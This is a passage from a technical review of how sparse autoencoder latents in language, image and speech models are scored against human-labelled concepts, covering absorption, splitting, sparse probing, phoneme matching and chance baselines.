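These scores are closely related to homogeneity and completeness, which Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007) combined in *V-Measure*. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) treats the importance matrix as a joint distribution of dimensions and factors, like the table of units and phones. If we divide every entry of $R$ by $K$, each factor has the same total weight, and disentanglement equals homogeneity. Completeness differs slightly, because Eastwood and Williams divide by the largest entropy that $L$ dimensions could have, while V-measure divides by their actual entropy. In the example, V-measure's completeness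 would be 0.67 instead of 0.75.

The entries in the matrix are importances, which depend on the predictor. One model, InfoGAN, had a disentanglement score of 0.75 with a linear predictor and 0.91 with a random forest, which can learn curved relationships. Completeness can also depend on the shape of a factor. The teapot's horizontal angle is circular, and a single number cannot represent it without a jump, so InfoGAN's code spread it over three dimensions. Low completeness can therefore be the right result for some concepts.

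In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) added measures of how complex a predictor must be to recover the factors and how large the code is. They note that a code that mixes every factor equally into every dimension scores 0 for disentanglement, even if a linear predictor can recover the factors perfectly. Larger codes tended to contain more information about the factors and make it easier to extract, so comparing codes of different sizes is as risky as comparing the purity of systems with different numbers of units.

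Disentanglement research has two limits that also affect sparse autoencoders. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can recover the factors that generated unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that the strict definition of disentanglement often applies only to toy datasets with factors chosen in advance.

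A perfect matching score would not guarantee that people understand the features. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that understanding depends on the person. For example, a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which may mean nothing to a patient. They also warn that a feature can match its own labels well while carrying information about an unrelated concept.

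### Scoring one latent or a few

The simplest score for an SAE latent is F1, which *DiscoPhon* applies to boundaries. For a latent, precision is the share of its active tokens that have the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's tokens on which it is active. For a single feature and concept, these correspond to purity and inverse purity. In the earlier example with 100 frames of /t/, unit 7 contained 60 of them and nothing else, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.75. Unit 12 contained 40 frames of /t/ and 30 of /d/, so its F1 for /t/ is 0.47.

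F1 and intersection over union (IoU) rank features in the same order, because F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. The IoU threshold in Network Dissection corresponds to an F1 of only 0.08. *Tree SAE* (2026), which tests latents on the first letters of words, counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4.

Sparse probing allows a concept to depend on several latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used set of eight tests for SAEs, compares each latent's average value on texts with and without the concept. It keeps the $k$ latents with the largest differences and trains a linear classifier on those alone. High accuracy with $k=1$ means one latent is nearly enough to detect the concept, and a large improvement at $k=5$ means the concept is spread across several latents.

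How widely a concept seems to be spread across latents depends on which concepts the test includes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran two versions of sparse probing on one SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. With the original five datasets, average accuracy rose from 72 percent with one latent to 85 percent with five. With a newer collection of 113 datasets and a more carefully fitted classifier, it rose only from 76 to 80 percent.

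Interventions can require far more latents than classification. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest set of latents needed to change which country the model places a city in. Their method selected between 2,828 and 12,900 of about 65,000 latents, depending on the type of SAE. The set had to work for many cities, so the number for any one city may be much smaller.

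Chanin also checked whether SAEBench's scores reflect true quality, using synthetic data built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs on the data and paired their latents one to one with the known features, using the same kind of assignment that *DiscoPhon* uses for units and phonemes. He measured an SAE's true quality as the average cosine similarity between paired directions. Accuracy on sparse probing for single features tracked true quality fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.70 at $k=1$ and 0.76 at $k=4$. At $k=16$, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 99 percent, although true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so accuracy no longer separated good SAEs from mediocre ones.

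Two other SAEBench tests did much worse. Both delete the latents most associated with a concept and measure the effect on classifiers. One gave a perfect set of features a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The other gave SAEs for a real language model lower scores the longer they trained, at least when it deleted 50 or more latents. Chanin recommends against using either.

### Feature splitting and absorption

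Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary has several latents for the varieties of a concept but none for the concept itself. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation marks, which may end up with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. In feature absorption, the general latent exists but doesn't activate on some cases that more specific latents cover. For example, a latent for numbers might stop responding to dates and percentages once those have their own latents.

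The training objective encourages absorption. Suppose a model's vector for the word "snake" is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{n}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ marks words that start with S and $\mathbf{n}$ marks snakes. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents active to reconstruct this vector. If the snake latent's decoder column is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{n}$ instead, that latent can reconstruct the vector alone, as long as the S latent stays off. The reconstruction is equally good with one fewer active latent, but the S latent now represents "starts with S, except for snake".

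F1 is a poor way to detect that a latent misses some examples of its concept. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that is active on 95 percent of them and fails on an arbitrary 5 percent. If it is never active on other words, its F1 is 0.97. Someone relying on the latent would have no warning about which words it misses.

Researchers measure absorption with the first letters of words, because anyone can label a word's first letter without dispute. The procedure has four steps:

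1. They train a linear classifier for each letter on the model's own activations. This gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ for the letter and confirms that the model represents it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses prompts that give a word followed by "has the first letter:".
2. They use sparse probing to find the letter's main latents. In the version that *Tree SAE* describes, an extra latent counts as evidence of splitting if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
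3. Among words that the classifier gets right, they look for those on which the main latents are inactive.
4. They check whether other latents supply the missing information. A latent with value $z_i$ and decoder column $\mathbf{g}_i$ contributes $z_i\,(\mathbf{g}_i \cdot \mathbf{p})$ in the letter's direction.

The absorption score is the share of words starting with a given letter that the main latents miss and other latents cover. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a latent that misses three words in ten. If other latents cover all three, the score is 30 percent. The version in SAEBench also detects partial absorption, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes as the general latent still being active, but more weakly than it should be.

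The fourth step matters because a latent can miss words for reasons other than absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that in some very sparse SAEs, the main latents were active on only 9 to 70 percent of a letter's words and no other latent covered the rest, so these SAEs had failed to represent the letter rather than absorbed it.

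Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, mostly with between 4,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption was worse when fewer latents could be active at once, as expected from the snake example. It also got worse as dictionaries grew, except in Matryoshka SAEs, where it hardly changed. A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the input by itself. The smallest has too few latents for individual words, so it has to learn general concepts and keep them complete. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that this design reduces both absorption and splitting.

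Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately than some other types of SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found the same trade-off on synthetic data, where Matryoshka SAEs matched the known features best but reconstructed activations poorly. The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. Among the large SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the oldest type did worst on absorption but had the best accuracy with a single latent when more than 200 latents were active at once.

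These results cover a narrow set of concepts. A dictionary without absorption in its letter latents may still have it in latents for other concepts. The tests also depend on the model representing the concept well. Karvonen and colleagues found quite different patterns for absorption and sparse probing on a much smaller language model, and suggest that this model may represent spelling and professions only weakly.

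K-means units can split a phoneme but can't absorb one in this sense. If a frame of /t/ belongs to the unit for aspirated /t/, it can't also belong to a general unit for /t/, so it isn't a failure that the general unit doesn't include that frame. In an SAE, both latents could be active, so a gap in the general one is a defect. A researcher can recover the split phoneme by combining the units that contain /t/. Adding the snake latent to a group for the letter S would fill one gap, but that latent also represents "snake", and every other absorbed word would need its own addition.

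### Different dictionaries from the same model

It is unclear which dictionary size gives the right features. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries score worse on several tests because they split concepts more finely. A researcher who finds a latent for punctuation in a small dictionary may find only separate latents for commas and question marks in a large one. These narrower latents aren't necessarily basic units, however. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes earlier work that trained a second SAE on the latents of the first and found that many were approximately mixtures of a few simpler components.

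Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs of the same size, trained on the same data from different random starting points, shared only about 30 percent of their features.

This instability may not affect the scores. When Hsu and colleagues repeated k-means on HuBERT's activations, PNMI hardly changed, but the runs may still have found different units. Two SAEs with mostly different latents could also do equally well on sparse probing. Small differences in score are also unreliable. Chanin compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each trained from three random starting points, and could confidently distinguish them on only 7 of 34 measures. On several of the others, a different variant scored best for each starting point.

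Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that sparse coding can recover a network's features, except for their order, if the network adds many features together and few are present at once. A one-to-one matching between dictionaries ignores order, so it should find nearly complete agreement. An overlap of 30 percent suggests that language models don't meet the theory's assumptions, or that SAE training stops at different imperfect solutions.

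The other 70 percent of features may still be meaningful, since two dictionaries could divide punctuation differently and both be useful. But if a concept has a good match in only one of several dictionaries, the match may be due more to that training run than to the model. Repeating the search in SAEs trained from other starting points would be a simple way to check.

### Do latents form hierarchies of concepts?

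Splitting would be less of a problem if a dictionary contained both the general concept and its varieties, clearly related to each other. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this on images. In a good hierarchy, a general latent for tennis should be active whenever a latent for tennis rackets is active, and stronger evidence for a racket should usually go with stronger evidence for tennis.

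They trained six types of SAE on the activations of three image-processing networks. For most types, they linked a specific latent to a general one if the general latent was usually active when the specific one was. They used 500,000 images to find these links and another 500,000 to test them.

A standard SAE already had the beginnings of a hierarchy. About a third of its latents had links, the specific latents generally responded to a narrower range of images than the general ones, and latents under the same general concept were similar. But most types of SAE produced few hierarchies with more than two levels. The exception was a form of Matryoshka SAE that nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary size.

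Grandien and colleagues often found "soft absorption" between linked general and specific latents: both are active, but a stronger response from the specific one tends to go with a weaker response from the general one. Soft absorption persisted in the Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce ordinary absorption. Another SAE had a built-in fixed hierarchy, so its general and specific latents were reliably active together, but the supposedly specific latents were often more abstract than the general ones or had no clear meaning.

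Some of the hierarchies that emerged differ from human categories. One group of birds included angels, probably because of their wings. A network trained on images with captions put swimming pools and billiard tables under a single concept, apparently because English uses the word "pool" for both. The study's scores can't reliably detect such cases because they measure similarity using the networks' own image vectors, not human judgments. The linking method may also understate ordinary absorption. If a general latent is usually off when a specific one is on, the method never links the two, so the pair isn't tested.

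### Descriptions written by language models

Automated interpretability starts from the latents, whereas all of these comparisons with labels start from a list of concepts. In the SAEBench version, a language model takes texts that activate a latent and describes what they share. It then uses the description to predict which texts activate the latent in a new mixture of activating and randomly chosen texts. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, which averaged 84 percent for the Gemma SAE that Chanin tested repeatedly.

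This method can name a concept that nobody had listed, such as "criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress", which Peng and colleagues cite as a latent from an SAE trained on political speeches. It also covers latents that tests with labelled concepts miss.

But the score is closer to purity than to a full test of correspondence. It measures whether each latent has a coherent description, and narrow latents are easier to describe. In SAEBench, description scores generally rose with dictionary size even as absorption worsened. The method also doesn't measure completeness, because that requires a list of the concepts that should be there. Every latent could have an accurate description while some concept the model uses has no latent.

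The random texts can also make the test too easy. Suppose a latent is active only on poodles but its description is "dogs". Few random texts mention dogs, so the predictions will be almost perfect. Texts about other breeds would expose the mistake. Another safeguard is to let the language model decline to give a description. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes sets of tokens by showing 30 examples from inside the set and 30 from outside it to Claude Haiku 5.5, which can answer "no clear pattern".

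Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, started with a fixed list of 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories. They used a model that compares sentences to find latents whose descriptions were similar in meaning to each concept. This lets researchers count how many concepts on the list have a candidate latent. But the search compares only text and never checks when the latent is active. A search for "fox" consistently returned latents about Fox News.

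### Are SAEs for discovery?

When the concept is known in advance, simpler methods often beat SAEs. Peng and colleagues discuss two large evaluations. In one, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. In the other, four simpler methods detected concepts better than the SAE did, and prompting or further training was better than the SAE at making a model write about a chosen concept. The detection results are unsurprising because an SAE's latents contain only part of the information in the activations.

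These results are compatible with Peng and colleagues' view that SAEs are best at finding unforeseen concepts. A researcher who wants to know what makes people click on headlines could test "surprise" with a simple classifier, but only after thinking of it. An SAE offers thousands of candidate features, and the researcher can look for those that predict clicks.

A feature's description can be wrong even when it fits the examples that activate the feature most. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines a feature whose most activating examples look like reasoning, with phrases about first steps and identifying the core issue. The feature responded to a set of words common in word problems and technical explanations, whatever the context. Sentences that contained no reasoning, such as "Collecting data happens first", activated it strongly.

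How much this matters depends on what the latent is used for. The headline researcher can label new headlines for surprise and test whether surprise predicts clicks. If it does, that finding holds even if the latent tracked surprise badly, because the latent only supplied the hypothesis. But someone who claims that a model represents surprise needs evidence that the latent tracks surprise, including in texts without the usual vocabulary.

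Using the latent to control the model requires still more evidence. Hoang and colleagues removed individual latents, each in many contexts, and recorded how the model's scores for possible next words changed. Few latents had a consistent effect. Latents associated with facts, such as a city's country, tended to have more orderly effects than those associated with operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, but even the fact latents usually pushed the output in several directions.

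## What do sparse autoencoders find in speech models?

Speech models let researchers test SAEs against a phoneme inventory. Several studies have trained SAEs on these models since 2025, but they mostly report interpretability measures rather than the scores that speech researchers use for k-means units. The latents clearly carry a lot of phonetic information, but it is less clear whether individual latents match phonemes, or whether they do so better than k-means units.

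### Do two SAEs find the same latents?

*AudioSAE* trains SAEs on small versions of HuBERT and Whisper. Each SAE has 6,144 latents, of which an average of 50 are active per frame. The training audio was about 40 percent speech, 45 percent music, and 15 percent other sounds.

To measure consistency, the researchers trained two SAEs on the same HuBERT activations from different random starting points and ran both on the same 500 recordings. They counted two latents as a match if the intersection over union of their active frames was above 0.5. The paper's summary says that over 50 percent of features are consistent, but the share depends on the layer and the type of audio:

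| HuBERT layer | Matched on speech | Matched on music | Matched on other sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6% | 7% |
| 4 | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 48% | 41% | 37% |
| 10 | 70% | 55% | 44% |
| 12 | 51% | 37% | 30% |

These are shares of all 6,144 latents. Some latents may never become active, so the shares among working latents could be higher.

Two SAEs could both learn a latent that tracks a speaker's voice or half of a phoneme, so consistency between SAEs doesn't show that a latent corresponds to a human concept. But consistency does make a match with a phoneme less likely to be an accident of one training run, at least in the later layers. Only 180 latents in HuBERT's last layer had a match in Whisper's. That is enough for several shared latents per phoneme, but most of each dictionary is specific to its model.

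### Erasing a vowel

*AudioSAE* also reports that erasing a concept requires removing only 19 to 27 percent of the latents. The two figures measure different things in an experiment on recordings of five people saying the names of English letters. The researchers ranked the latents by how well each one separated the letter "A" from the other vowels, then removed them in that order, retraining a simple classifier after each removal. After 1,152 removals, or 19 percent, the classifier could hardly recognise "A", but it could still recognise the other vowels until more than 27 percent of the latents were gone. This gap is evidence that some latents are specific to "A".

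Erasing one vowel took the removal of 1,152 latents, but when the researchers instead added latents one at a time, one or two were enough to recognise a vowel accurately. The larger number therefore need not mean that 1,152 latents each represent the vowel. Erasure takes so many more because a classifier can combine latents that are each only weakly related to the vowel. Suppose a latent's average value is 0.1 standard deviations higher on "A" than on other vowels. A classifier using only this latent would be about 52 percent accurate on two equally common classes. With 400 independent latents like it, the combined difference is $0.1 \times \sqrt{400} = 2$ standard deviations, and accuracy rises to 84 percent. Erasing the vowel would then mean removing most of the 400, even though none of them represents "A" in any useful sense.

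The number also depends on the classifier. With regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights, removing 160 to 400 latents was enough. The researchers prefer the larger figure from the unpenalised classifier because a penalised one may miss information that is still there. But they had more latents than training examples, which made the unpenalised classifier unstable.

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with the erasure figure. It found that in every layer of HuBERT, a subspace (a limited set of directions) holds nearly all the usable information about phones. That information can still be spread over many latents, because a latent that mostly tracks something else may point partly into the phone subspace. Deleting the whole latent to remove that part also removes the other information it tracks.

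The erasure figure is thus a poor substitute for completeness. It is roughly an upper limit on the number of latents that represent a vowel, and the one or two needed for detection are a lower limit. Detecting a vowel with so few latents is also weak evidence for the SAE, because one or two of HuBERT's original 768 dimensions worked just as well.

### Labelling latents with phonemes

Another test in *AudioSAE* comes closer to the speech scores. It used forced alignments of 1,000 recordings to label a latent with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the latent's active frames. A frame counted as correct if at least one active latent had the right label. Accuracy for the last layer was 89 percent for HuBERT and 92 percent for Whisper.

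This resembles purity with majority assignment but is much more lenient. K-means gives one guess per frame, while an SAE with 50 active latents can give up to 50, and wrong guesses aren't penalized. If the active latents had random labels from a list of 40 phonemes, at least one would be right 22 percent of the time with 10 latents and 72 percent with 50. The labels in the experiment were far from random, but this leniency means the 89 percent can't be compared with the purity of about 0.69 that Poli, Chemla and Dupoux found for HuBERT's k-means units.

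Some latents also seem to split phonemes. Many of the latents whose activity correlated with listeners' brain signals responded mostly to a particular vowel, but not to every instance of it. They would have high precision and low recall for that vowel, like a k-means unit that contains one allophone of a phoneme.

Phoneme labels are particularly useful here because automatic descriptions worked badly. One latent responded to the sound "ba", but the automatic pipeline described it as "a man is speaking". The pipeline's captioning model, trained mainly on music and other sounds, missed phonetic detail.

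### High-variance latents in HuBERT

Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the final feed-forward layer of a large HuBERT model. The data were 762,438 frames from TIMIT's training set, a little over four hours of speech. About 3 percent of the latents were active at a time. Parra examined the ten latents whose values varied most and concluded that they consistently aligned with phonetic events.

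The evidence for alignment is mostly visual. Parra plotted the frames in which each latent exceeded its own 99th percentile and saw that these frames came in bursts. But any latent exceeds its 99th percentile in 1 percent of frames, and neighbouring frames of speech are similar, so even a random direction in HuBERT's space would probably produce bursts.

The comparison with phonetic labels is more informative. Parra averaged each latent's activity over broad classes such as vowels, stops and affricates (sounds like the "ch" of "chip"). Four of the ten latents responded most to affricates, while three responded to every class. These averages do not show what share of a latent's active frames belong to a given class. Suppose affricates make up 1 percent of frames, and a latent is active on half of the affricate frames and 5 percent of the others. It would be active ten times as often on affricates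 as on other frames, but only about 9 percent of its active frames would be affricates.

Parra also grouped the sparse codes with k-means and found that a few clusters were strongly associated with silence, vowels or stops. The study gives no chance level for these associations and no comparison with random latents or with k-means on HuBERT's own activations. Parra chose between SAEs partly by how good their latents looked, which could favour clear-cut results.

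Although Parra's SAE used no labels, the underlying model, hubert-large-ls960-ft, is a version of HuBERT that was further trained on 960 hours of transcribed speech. The final layer is closest to the model's letter predictions, so phonetic latents there may owe a good deal to the transcripts.

### Do latents separate the phone from the voice?

Unlike k-means, an SAE could in principle represent the phone and the voice with separate latents. In *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders*, Guta, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that optimizing for accurate reconstruction and sparsity alone did not separate the two. They therefore trained SAEs with 5,120 latents, using phone labels to shape one group of latents and speaker labels to shape another.

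Even then, a newly trained classifier given only the phone group picked the right speaker out of 251 in 99.8 percent of recordings. The researchers then added adversaries, which are classifiers trained to recover the unwanted information while the SAE is trained to make them fail. Speaker accuracy from the phone group fell to 6.2 percent with one way of dividing the latents and 0.6 percent with another, where chance is about 0.4 percent, but the phone error rate roughly doubled, from under 5 percent to about 9 or 10 percent.

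They tested the result on 250 pairs of recordings. When they replaced the voice latents of one recording with those of another person, a classifier identified the new speaker at least 97 percent of the time and still found the original phones more than 99 percent of the time. This is strong evidence that the two groups encode different information, but the labels and adversaries created the separation. In an ordinary SAE, individual latents might separate phone from voice better than the group results suggest. Speakers differ in accent, so even latents that perfectly tracked narrow phones would carry some information about the speaker.

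### Accurate prediction without matching concepts

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, audited seven audio encoders with SAEs and with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the next layer's activations instead of rebuilding its own input. The usual measure of accuracy is the share of variance explained:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert \mathbf{y}_t - \hat{\mathbf{y}}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert \mathbf{y}_t - \bar{\mathbf{y}} \rVert^2}$$

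Here $\mathbf{y}_t$ is the next layer's vector for frame $t$, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_t$ is the prediction and $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ is the average vector. The transcoders reached an $R^2$ of up to 0.998, but in one Whisper model, no route between layers was specific to a single class. Across all the layer transitions the audit examined, the correlation between $R^2$ and specificity to one class was only 0.123, so each accounts for about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other.

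One reason for this gap is that $R^2$ gives most weight to whatever varies most. If the difference between /p/ and /b/ accounted for 0.1 percent of the variance, a transcoder could miss it entirely and still score 0.998. The score can also be high because consecutive layers tend to be similar. Each transformer layer adds an update to its input, so copying the input unchanged might already explain much of the variance.

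Many different dictionaries can also make equally good predictions. A toy example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, shows how the wrong one can win. The model simply takes the absolute value of each entry in a list of numbers. The training data often repeat one list, $\mathbf{p}$, whose first three entries are 1 and whose other entries are 0. The transcoder learns a latent that recognises $\mathbf{p}$ as a whole and outputs $\mathbf{p}$:

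$$\mathbf{y} \mathrel{+}= \mathbf{p}\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The prediction is right, but the model handles each entry separately and doesn't treat $\mathbf{p}$ specially. One latent replaces three, which sparse training rewards. In speech, a very common word could similarly get its own latent, which would then cover parts of several phonemes.

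The audit's finding doesn't rule out phoneme latents in Whisper. The encoders it examined serve many purposes, including recognising sound events, music and emotion, and a route that isn't specific to one of those classes can still be specific to a phoneme. The audit also found large differences between models. In CLAP-HTSAT, an encoder trained to match sounds with captions, about eight SAE latents on average carried the evidence for a label, whereas speech encoders spread it over broader sets of less specific latents.

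When Batra and colleagues added noise to the audio, the Whisper model's overall vectors kept roughly the same direction, but the latents that its classifier relied on stopped firing. A latent that matches a phoneme on clean audiobooks might therefore stop matching it in a noisy room.

### How these measures compare with the speech scores

Neither *AudioSAE* nor Parra reports homogeneity or completeness for phonemes. *AudioSAE* compares its best latents with randomly selected ones when classifying gender, accent, emotion and background noise, but reports phoneme accuracy without a random baseline.

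*Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025) reports completeness, in Eastwood and Williams's sense, for SAEs on HuBERT, WavLM and two other audio models. Its human categories are acoustic properties of singing, such as pitch and loudness. Completeness was higher for the SAEs than for the original activations, and it rose as fewer latents were active. Some of the SAEs' advantage may come from the formula, which gives higher scores to representations with more dimensions. For example, a property spread evenly over ten dimensions scores 0.65 in a 768-dimensional representation and 0.70 in an SAE with 2,048 latents.

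The closest equivalent to PNMI comes from Peng, Chen and Hain (2026), in *Difference in Task Performance on Sparse Speech Representations*. They treat each latent as on or off, calculate how much information it gives about a label such as the phone, and add up the results:

$$I(\mathbf{z};y) = \sum_i \big[H(z_i) - H(z_i \mid y)\big]$$

Adding up the information from each latent is correct only if the latents are independent. If ten latents were active on exactly the frames of /s/, and /s/ made up 5 percent of speech, each would provide 0.29 bits. The sum would be 2.9 bits, although the ten together provide no more information than one. Peng, Chen and Hain defend the assumption by noting that pairs of latents share close to zero information. But a latent active on 1 percent of frames has only 0.08 bits of entropy, so two such latents could never share much, and small overlaps can add up over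 thousands of latents.

They also trained phone recognisers on SAE codes from WavLM. The phone error rate fell from 7.7 percent with 1,536 latents and 32 active to 4.7 percent with 4,608 latents and 256 active. These figures measure how much phonetic information the whole code retains. Comparing SAEs with k-means this way would be unfair, because one of 500 k-means units carries at most 9 bits, while a choice of 50 SAE latents out of 6,144 can carry about 415.

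### A direct comparison with k-means

No published study appears to have scored SAE latents and k-means units from the same layer against the same phone labels. Poli, Luthra and colleagues have done the k-means half, calculating PNMI and ABX errors for 256 units from each of HuBERT's intermediate layers. K-means is also a strong baseline. When *Kanade* (2026) compared several ways of turning speech into tokens, k-means had the best PNMI and ABX scores.

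A fair comparison could work as follows:

1. Take a HuBERT model that has never seen transcripts and choose a middle-to-late layer, where *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* found that phone purity usually peaks. Train k-means and the SAE on the same unlabelled speech.
2. Turn the SAE into a set of units by giving each frame the number of its strongest latent. Calculate homogeneity and completeness for both systems, with as many k-means clusters as there are latents that are ever strongest.
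3. Turn the k-means units into yes-or-no features. For each phone, use one set of recordings to choose the best single feature, the best pair and so on, and measure F1 on another set. Do the same with the latents.
4. Repeat both tests from several random starting points and with a random dictionary of the same size.

The second step favours k-means because it keeps only one of the active latents. The third lets the SAE use several latents at once. *GSLM2* (2026) provides a precedent for matching the number of units. It compares codes that a speech encoder learned during training with k-means units from the same encoder. Reducing the k-means units from 256 to 129, to match the number of codes in use, lowered their ABX error from 6.63 to 6.15 percent, but the learned codes still did better.

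The third step needs k-means runs with several numbers of units. With the 500 units that Poli, Chemla and Dupoux tested, the unit that captured the most frames of a phone captured only 9 percent of them on average. Even with perfect precision, the best single unit could average an F1 of no more than 0.17. Almost any broad latent would beat that, but k-means with 50 units would be harder to beat.

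Varying how many latents can be active per frame would also help. An SAE with one active latent per frame is close to k-means, except that it can scale each centre up or down. If allowing more active latents reduced the number needed for each phone, with no loss of precision, the extra latents would probably be taking over information about voice or context. If each phone still needed about as many latents as k-means units, the splitting of phones across units would more likely come from HuBERT's representation than from the k-means rule that each frame belongs to one cluster.

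## How can a real match be told from chance and correlation?

A high score can mislead because some latents in a large dictionary will match a concept by accident, and others can track something that usually accompanies the concept, such as a tennis court when the label is "sports ball". A comparison between latents and k-means units therefore needs a random dictionary of the same size as a control.

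Suppose a concept is present in 10 of 20 images, and each latent fires on 10 of them at random. Each latent has about a 1 in 87 chance of firing on at least eight of the concept's ten images, which gives an F1 of 0.8 or more. A dictionary of 128 latents would contain one or two such latents on average, and a dictionary of 4,096 would contain about 47. On new images, the F1 of these latents would fall to about 0.5.

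With thousands of images, luck alone can't produce scores this high, but an SAE may still match a concept without having learned it. Even an untrained SAE receives its vectors from a trained model, and those vectors contain information about the concept. Each of its latents responds to a random direction, and among thousands of random directions, a few may separate images with the concept from images without it fairly well. These latents will also separate new images.

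A latent that tracks something correlated with a concept can score much higher than one that matches the concept by chance. Suppose that, of 1,000 images, 100 show a ball and 90 show tennis, and 80 of the tennis images show a ball. A latent that fires on every tennis image and on nothing else has an F1 of 0.84 for balls, even though it fires on tennis images whether or not they show a ball.

### Matching a concept to a set of latents

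Klotz and colleagues designed their evaluation to deal with both problems. They used two image models, CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. Each model turns an image into a single vector. They trained four types of SAE on these vectors (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), in six sizes from 128 to 4,096 latents. The types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents, which was usually 32 per image.

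The human labels came from two collections. One has photographs of birds labeled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and belly pattern. The other, COCO, has everyday scenes labeled for 80 kinds of object.

One attribute may be split among several latents, so they developed a method called Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit to find a set of latents for each concept. It treats every latent as either on or off for each image, and works as follows:

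1. List the images that have the concept.
2. Find the latent that best matches the images still on the list.
3. Join it to the latents already chosen by logical OR, so that the set fires on an image if any of its latents does. If this improves the set's F1 for the concept, keep the latent. Otherwise, stop.
4. Remove the images on which the new latent fires from the list, and return to step 2 until the set reaches its maximum size, usually three.

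Suppose a concept holds in images 1 to 10 of 20, and a dictionary has three latents:

| Latent | Fires on images | F1 for the concept | F1 for images 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 6 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 6 to 11 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| C | 1 to 5 | 0.67 | 0 |

The two latents with the best individual scores are A and C. Together they fire on images 1 to 6, the same images as A alone, so F1 stays at 0.75. The pursuit also starts with A, but then adds B, which best matches the remaining images, 7 to 10. A and B together fire on images 1 to 11, which covers the whole concept with one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.95.

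(One formula in the paper joins the latents by AND, although its text and algorithm use OR. With AND, the set of A and B would fire only on image 6, and its F1 would be 0.18.)

Precision matters more than recall in choosing each latent, because later latents can add missing images but can't remove false alarms. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend choosing latents by a weighted version of F1. If $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, it is

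$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

Suppose the dictionary also has a latent D that fires on images 1 to 16. Its F1 is 0.77, slightly above A's, so a search based on F1 would start with D. No images would then remain on the list, and the search would stop with six false alarms. The weighted score is 0.88 for A and 0.68 for D, so a search based on that score starts with A and then finds B.

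Joining latents by OR suits concepts that split into varieties, such as punctuation marks or the allophones of /t/. It doesn't suit the paper's motivating example, "striped belly", which an SAE might split into one latent for stripes and another for the belly region. Joined by OR, these two would also fire on a bird with striped wings. Detecting a striped belly requires both latents to fire, and the pursuit can't represent that condition.

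### Subtracting the score of an untrained SAE

More latents give the pursuit more chances to find an accidental match. Klotz and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained SAEs, and their scores rose steadily with dictionary size for both models and both collections. The adjusted score therefore subtracts the untrained score from the trained one:

$$\Delta\text{MATCHScore} = \text{MATCHScore} - F_{1,\text{untrained}}$$

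where MATCHScore is the average F1 over all concepts.

Subtracting the untrained SAE's score resembles the adjustment for chance in adjusted mutual information, but without the rescaling that makes a perfect match score 1. The best possible adjusted score therefore falls as the untrained score rises. Suppose a small dictionary scores 0.55 when trained and 0.15 when untrained, while a large one scores 0.60 and 0.25. The adjusted scores are 0.40 and 0.35, so the small dictionary ranks higher. Dividing each by the largest possible improvement over the untrained SAE (0.85 and 0.75) gives 0.47 for both. Some of the apparent disadvantage of large dictionaries could therefore come from leaving out the rescaling.

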